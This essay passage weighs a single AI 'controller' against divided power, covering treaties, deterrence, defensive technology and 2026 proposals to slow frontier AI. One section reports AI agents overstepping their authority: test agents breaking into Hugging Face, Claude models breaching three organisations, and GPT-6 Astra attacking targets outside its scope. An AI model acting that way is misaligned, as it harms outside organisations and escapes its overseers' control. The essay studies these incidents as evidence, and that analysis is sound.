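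AI might make an end date easier to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, and let a country commit itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate after an attack with weapons of mass destruction. A controller might bind itself in the same way to shut down on a certain day, but it would then shut down even in the middle of a pandemic. Allowing exceptions for emergencies would avoid that, but someone would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

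Handing power back in stages would be safer than doing it all at once. The controller might let people inspect nuclear reactors for 10 years while it checked their work, and then let them take over disease monitoring. If they failed, it could step in again. This would give people practice and reveal problems while they were still small. But as long as the controller could take everything back, it would still hold supreme power. A real transfer would need a step after which the controller could not take power back, and people would have to take that step without being certain they were ready.

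### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

A controller's limits are an extreme version of the limits AI companies already place on what an agent may touch. In 2026, agents exceeded their authority several times.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

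The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

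These results imply that leading developers could not yet reliably keep their most capable agents within limits, even when the limits covered only a single task. A controller's limits would have to cover everything it did. The results also make it hard to assume that more capable models will respect limits better. The comparison between Astra and Sol is only weak evidence on that point, since a model may complete more attacks because it is more skilled, not more willing to attempt them.

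These results do not show that AI agents want to rule. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. The results are also weak evidence about whether goals would drift over centuries, since an agent can overstep its instructions in an afternoon without its goals changing. Developers may also find better training methods.

All of these failures happened while people could still respond. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents and later kept a model off the market. If a controller that already ruled the world exceeded its scope, people could respond only if it let them.

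## Containing the same threats with power divided

Hugging Face could disclose the attack by OpenAI's agents because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face. Nobody would have that independence under a singleton, so it matters whether the safety its supporters promise requires a single power.

Containing some of these threats doesn't require a singleton, an authority that no one can challenge. To close a secret weapons laboratory, an authority has to be able to overrule the state that shelters it. A group of states could do that together and still be unable to rule one another. It is harder to say whether they would succeed every time.

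### Kant, Wendt and Deudney

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that states with no authority above them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting. He admitted that a world republic was the rational solution, but he preferred separate states to a single power that had absorbed the others. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that such a power would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed the seeds of good and then collapsed into anarchy. He proposed instead a federation of free states that would keep the peace among its members without ruling them, and he accepted that war might still break out.

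Part of this argument depends on the limits of human officials. A controller with sensors and robots everywhere could enforce a rule as firmly in a remote village as in the capital. The world despotism Kant feared might therefore last indefinitely instead of collapsing as he expected, which makes it more frightening.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt took the opposite view in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003). He argued that better weapons leave states less able to protect themselves alone, and that people and states struggle for recognition as equals until they get it. He thought only a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence could guarantee that recognition to everyone, and he expected a world state within perhaps 100 to 200 years. Countries could keep their own armies within it, as long as something could command a joint response to threats.

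Wendt thought an empire that conquered the world would be unstable because its subjects would keep fighting for recognition. But a controller that could put down every revolt could stay in power without giving anyone recognition. His argument is therefore poor support for the hopeful claim, even if he is right that the world will unite.

Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), agreed with Wendt that nuclear weapons had made a world of unrestrained states too dangerous. But he argued that states could bind one another so that none could dominate, without a ruler over them. He called this arrangement "negarchy". His main example is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and the constitution divided the federal government into branches that could check one another. For nuclear weapons, he favoured mutual arms control and tighter restraints on the leaders who can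 order their use.

The American arrangement broke down in 1861, and the civil war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. A similar breakdown among nuclear states could kill far more, so mutual restraint has to be very reliable.

### Treaties with verification

A treaty can stop an arms race if each side would rather stop than continue and can check that the others are complying. The parties agree on a limit, declare what they have, let inspectors in and threaten to respond if someone cheats. Under a treaty they signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites.

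Treaties fail when nobody can check compliance or when a party leaves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme after signing it. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A single AI controller could forbid withdrawal, whereas the remaining members of a treaty must decide whether stopping a departing state is worth a war.

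An AI treaty could limit large data centres, which inspectors can find. But inspections take time, and fast AI progress would leave inspectors less of it. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden project in any given year. They would have a 66 per cent chance of finding one that needed three years to succeed, but only an 11 per cent chance if it needed four months.

### Deterrence between AI projects

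States might also restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state's project seemed likely to give that state control over everyone else, or to produce an AI that nobody could control, rival states could disable it. They would probably begin with cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would have much reason to start such a project.

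Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist, not as a call to attack anyone. They contrast it with two more aggressive ideas. One is that a single country should seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence. The other is that somebody should use advanced AI for a "pivotal act", such as destroying the chips that rival AIs would need. Both would end the danger by using a decisive lead, which MAIM aims to keep anyone from getting.

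*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race but argues that it would probably slow AI progress, not halt it for good. Deterrence also risks military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

Nuclear deterrence relies on a nuclear attack being unmistakable, but under MAIM a state has to act on a guess about what a rival's project will become. If it waits for proof, a rival whose research had suddenly accelerated might already be too far ahead, but acting on weak evidence might start a war over an ordinary data centre. MAIM also doesn't deter a small group with a pathogen, because there is no big project to threaten.

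### Technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a less confrontational approach in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters, rapid vaccines and software that is much harder to hack.

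Some defences could stop an engineered epidemic without anyone having to identify the attacker or watch people's homes. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. Suppose each infected person would pass it to three others. Air filters and germ-killing lamps that halved transmission would reduce this to 1.5. Masks that cut the remaining transmission by 40 per cent would reduce it to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out.

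The same measures would fail against a disease as contagious as measles. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would still infect 4.5 with the measures in place. People would also have to install the filters and lamps before the attack, and no similar defence exists against a nuclear explosion in a city. Defensive technology can turn some of Bostrom's black balls grey, but it may not be able to do this for all of them.

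Buterin doubted that defence alone would be enough if superintelligence came within a few years. In January 2025, he suggested giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Chips in large data centres would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. A signature would work for every chip or for none, so the signatories couldn't shut down only their rivals. This is a very narrow kind of central power, and any one body could stop all these chips by refusing to sign. The scheme would depend on there being no large secret supply of chips that work without signatures.

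### Overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations, some for centuries, without a single owner or central government in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described farmers around Valencia who took turns drawing water, monitored one another, and elected officials to settle disputes. Rule-breakers usually paid small fines. She later argued for a similar *polycentric* approach to climate change, in which cities, regions, states and international bodies all act, and none has final authority over the whole problem.

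A system with divided power can keep working when one part fails. If a national regulator ignored a dangerous laboratory, its DNA supplier might refuse an order, an insurer might cancel its cover, or a foreign government might complain. Different places can also try different rules and copy what works.

But Ostrom's farmers could see each other's fields, expected to deal with one another for years, and could survive a few thefts of water while they improved their rules. People trying to prevent an engineered plague might have none of these advantages. Overlapping authorities are therefore most promising for damage that builds up gradually, such as that from carbon emissions, and least promising where one successful cheat could kill billions. An attacker could also look for the supplier with the weakest rules, unless the authorities agreed on minimum standards.

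### Surviving a century

Suppose ten actors, such as states or AI companies, could each destroy civilisation, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. If these chances are independent and never change, civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.999 to the power of 1,000, for ten actors over 100 years). If each actor's yearly risk is 0.01 per cent instead, the chance of survival rises to about 90 per cent.

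Suppose a controller would prevent all these disasters but has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. People would then have an 80 per cent chance of being alive and free of tyranny a century later. Those odds are far better than in the first divided world and worse than in the second. A controller and a divided world offer equal odds when each actor's yearly risk is about 0.022 per cent, or one in 4,500. Nobody has measured such a risk to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size is enough to change which option is better.

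This comparison assumes tyranny is as bad as extinction, which many people would dispute. If we score a free future as 1, extinction as 0 and tyranny as *v*, the controller's expected score is 0.8 + 0.2*v*, while the divided worlds still score 0.37 and 0.90.

| Value of life under tyranny (*v*) | Controller's score | Better option if each actor's risk is 0.1% | Better option if each actor's risk is 0.01% |
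|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, nearly as good as freedom | 0.95 | Controller | Controller |
| 0, as bad as extinction | 0.80 | Controller | Divided power |
| −1, clearly worse than extinction | 0.60 | Controller | Divided power |
| −3, far worse than extinction | 0.20 | Divided power | Divided power |

The controller is better in both cases if *v* is above about 0.52, and divided power is better in both if *v* is below about −2.2. Between those values, which is better depends on the actors' risks. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the controller because one of them thinks life under a tyrant would be worth living.

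The calculation leaves out the danger of creating the controller. If the attempt had a 15 per cent chance of starting a war that destroyed civilisation, the chance of surviving the century under the controller would fall from 80 per cent to 68. The calculation also leaves out any progress that the divided world might make. If better treaties and defences halved the 0.1 per cent risk every ten years, the divided world's chance of surviving the century would be about 82 per cent instead of 37, slightly better than the controller's 80.

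A longer period favours the controller, because in this example its risk of tyranny comes only once. Even if each of the ten actors has only a 0.01 per cent chance a year of destroying civilisation, the chance that none has done so falls below 80 per cent after about 223 years. Divided power therefore has to keep getting safer to remain the better choice. But the controller's risk might recur, since its limits could also fail later.

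### Whether divided power would last

People who favour a single authority can reply that this calculation assumes an unrealistically stable divided world. One actor might take over, and it might be much worse than a carefully designed controller. Suppose that divided power has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing into an unplanned singleton, which would have a 60 per cent chance of being a tyranny. In the safer divided world, the chance of a century without extinction or tyranny would then drop from 90 per cent to about 74 per cent, below the controller's 80 per cent.

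This is a serious reply, because a country that expects one power to win has a motive to break any agreement that holds it back. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). "SI" stands for super intelligence, meaning AI. But the reply also holds only if the planned singleton would be much safer than the unplanned one. If both had a 60 per cent chance of becoming tyrannies, divided power would be much the better choice by this calculation. And trying to create the good singleton first could cause the collapse, because rivals would see it as just another bid for control.

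Another reply is that divided power is too slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei was not arguing for a singleton, but the comparison helps those who do. If a new weapon could spread within days, a treaty that took years to negotiate would be useless against it.

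Slow institutions can partly make up for their slowness by agreeing on automatic responses in advance, as they would under Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures. They can also try to slow down AI.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for this in September. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down would not mean halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

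1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

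Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which supplies what the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, and OpenAI followed. The second step drew a lawsuit within a week. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies, claiming that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law and gives customers less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but Amodei wanted coordination because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

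Current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance from 2014 offers a model for sharing technical information about threats, but doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. There is good reason to be suspicious of such an agreement, since it could protect the leading companies instead of the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

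On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and limits on the general pace of AI development. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the last principle would stop models from passing certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match, but Amodei did not say what those levels should be.

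Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. If the wait applied to every generation, no company could go through more than about four to six generations a year, however fast its AI did research. The rule would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

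Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short. He supposes that a runaway process might need six more generations of Claude, and six such waits add up to only 84 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

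*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, set out four ways to make developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause, submit to one shared auditor, or be legally required to pause. Amodei's two essays move from voluntary pausing towards a legal requirement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the risk assessments and tests would have any force. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

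Other developers have made related proposals. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection.

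According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Congressman Greg Casar argued that slowing AI development was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would prevent both a superintelligent controller and the threats it might protect people from, but only if other countries adopted it too.

### Talks between the United States and China

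The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants any slowdown to leave China behind the United States and that he supports strict controls on chip exports. That makes his third step much harder. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, they dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. But that November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

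Both governments reacted coldly to Amodei's September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, and reports that Trump also rejected a slowdown. Yet later that month the two leaders agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue on AI.

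Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it.

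At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said, however, that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". China would prefer the United Nations to have the central role. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

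The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, American officials would need a quick way to persuade China that they had not ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

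A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a war, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. It also depends on governments knowing what their own companies' systems have done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.
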